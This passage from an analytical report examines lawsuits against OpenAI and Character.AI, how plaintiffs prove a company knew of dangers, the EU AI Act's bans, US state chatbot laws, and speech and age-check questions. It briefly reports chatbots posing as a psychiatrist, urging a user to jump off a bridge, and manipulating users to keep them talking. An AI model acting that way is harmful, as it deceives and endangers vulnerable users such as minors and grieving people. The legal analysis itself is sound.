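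| Pennsylvania against Character.AI's maker | A chatbot posed as a psychiatrist | Filed in May 2026; the company is now bankrupt |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | False claims of safety | Filed in June and October 2026 |

Many private lawsuits against OpenAI are proceeding together in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, according to Bernard and Hendrix. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes families waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

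Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. Consumer protection laws usually let a state pursue a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular person's injury. The states may therefore not have to prove specific causation, as the families must, but a win would not establish that ChatGPT had killed anyone.

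OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence would be harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, since OpenAI's staff had reportedly discussed going to the police about the shooter.

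Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case 26-11603). It owed more than $50 million and planned an auction with a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits and leaves plaintiffs competing with other creditors. States can generally continue to enforce their laws, but they cannot collect money from the company in the usual way. The attorneys general filed a notice about the sale, but it was not a formal objection, Bot Mutiny reports.

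### Proving that a company knew

A company is more likely to lose a lawsuit if it knew about a danger, and a jury may add punitive damages if it did nothing about it. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore look for internal warnings, test results and earlier complaints.

The Garcia case shows how internal warnings can be used to argue that a company knew of a defect. In 2021, Google refused to release LaMDA, a language model that Character.AI's founders had helped build there, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problem after 2021, and that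 the court could not yet consider such evidence. That is a good reason not to treat the warning as proof, but it doesn't justify ending the case before both sides could produce their evidence.

A test result can be stronger evidence than a general worry because it shows how the product behaved. But software can flag a message without any employee seeing it, as may have happened with Adam Raine's messages. A court would then have to decide whether the company "knew" about something that only its software had detected.

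User complaints can help establish when a company learned of a problem. Oberoi describes an email in Kentucky's lawsuit that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025. It quoted a chatbot telling the user to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had notice of such replies from that date. The email cannot show what the company knew before Setzer died a year earlier.

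This use of evidence gives companies an incentive not to look for problems. A company that runs 10,000 tests and finds 40 dangerous replies has created a document that a jury may see, which it could have avoided by not testing. Nobody has measured whether lawsuits have discouraged chatbot companies from looking for problems.

Ignorance is only a partial defence, however, because negligence also covers dangers that a careful company would have discovered. In American federal courts, claimants also generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective.

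Lawmakers could further reduce the incentive not to look for harms by requiring every company to test. JCOTS recommends that companies file risk assessments with Virginia's mental health agency and report harmful incidents. Lawmakers could also keep some safety reports out of court. A 2005 American law does this for certain hospital reports, but patients can still use their medical records as evidence. A similar rule for chatbots should still let families use the chat logs.

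### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A company that sells a homework chatbot would have to consider that lonely pupils will probably confide in it.

But the Act uses this definition mainly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Makers of these systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Most companion apps are not on the high-risk list. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

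Two of the Act's bans are more relevant to companion AI, and both have applied since 2 February 2025.

| | Harmful manipulation | Exploitation of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
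| Harm | Significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely | Significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely |

A company can break either ban without intending harm, and the harm can build up over time. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The thresholds would still exclude much objectionable behaviour. A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say may be manipulative, but briefly delaying a user once is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if the same tactic kept a 13-year-old awake every night for months.

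The ban on exploitation also omits some obvious vulnerabilities, including grief. The Act's examples of a specific social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. If a company charged a widower an unfair price to keep his AI companion, the ban might protect him if he were very old, but probably not just because he was lonely.

People who have already suffered harm may get more help from the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and includes medically recognised psychological injury. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume the product was defective.

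### What American states require

By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. New York and California acted first, and several other states modelled their proposals on California's law, SB 243.

| Requirement | New York (2025) | California's SB 243 (2025) | Common provisions in later state proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | When a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human | At regular intervals |
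| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services | Detect a crisis and refer the user to help |
| Limits for minors | No separate rules | No sexually explicit material for known minors, and a break reminder every three hours | Limits on sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design |
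| Reporting | None | Annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Annual reports on safety and incidents |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Lawsuits by people whom a violation has injured | Attorney general |

Disclosure is probably the weakest of these protections. People can grow attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours each night would never see a reminder that appears every three hours. Crisis protocols address a more serious danger, but a law that requires only a referral does not cover what the chatbot writes after the referral.

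JCOTS identifies further weaknesses. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, most states have no technical agency to clarify them, and attorneys general have few staff to spare. California exempts smart speakers and video games, and such laws could end up exempting mainstream chatbots too, in which case they would not protect most of the people who use AI for company.

Congress could replace some of these rules. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House by August 2026, would require disclosures to minors, crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act would set similar rules and stop states from passing their own on the same matters. The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. None had become law when JCOTS reported.

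### Speech, privacy and age checks

Goldman argues that any string of words is by definition speech, whether a person or a machine produces it. He also thinks Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas fails, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app says. This is persuasive for some features. For example, a rule against companions begging users to stay restricts words, even if lawmakers call it a design standard. It is less persuasive for a rule that users must be able to delete an account in two taps.

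Even if a chatbot's output is speech, companies may be liable for some of it. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it violated free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide, including with words that enable it. The case concerned criminal law and a human speaker, but it suggests that families may have a stronger claim when a companion gives detailed information about suicide methods than when it offers general encouragement.

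Goldman also wrote in May 2025 that the First Amendment prohibited mandatory age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. The following month the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. The ruling means that mandatory age checks are not always unconstitutional, but it does not settle whether a state can require one before someone talks to a chatbot about homework or loneliness.

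Age checks also threaten privacy. Suppose 100,000 of an app's million users are under 18, and software that estimates age catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of adults. The software would miss 10,000 minors, and it would flag 45,000 adults, who would have to prove their age, perhaps by uploading a passport. On a romantic chatbot site, a leak could connect their names to their sexual conversations. A separate service could confirm that someone is over 18 without sending the app their name, but users would have to trust that service too.

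JCOTS suggests that companies could rely less on age checks by giving everyone a version that does not flatter, flirt or imitate feelings, and requiring an account to turn those features on. Parents could control the accounts of minors. A teenager could still lie about their age when creating an account, so companies would need some kind of age check for the riskiest features, but not for uses such as help with algebra.
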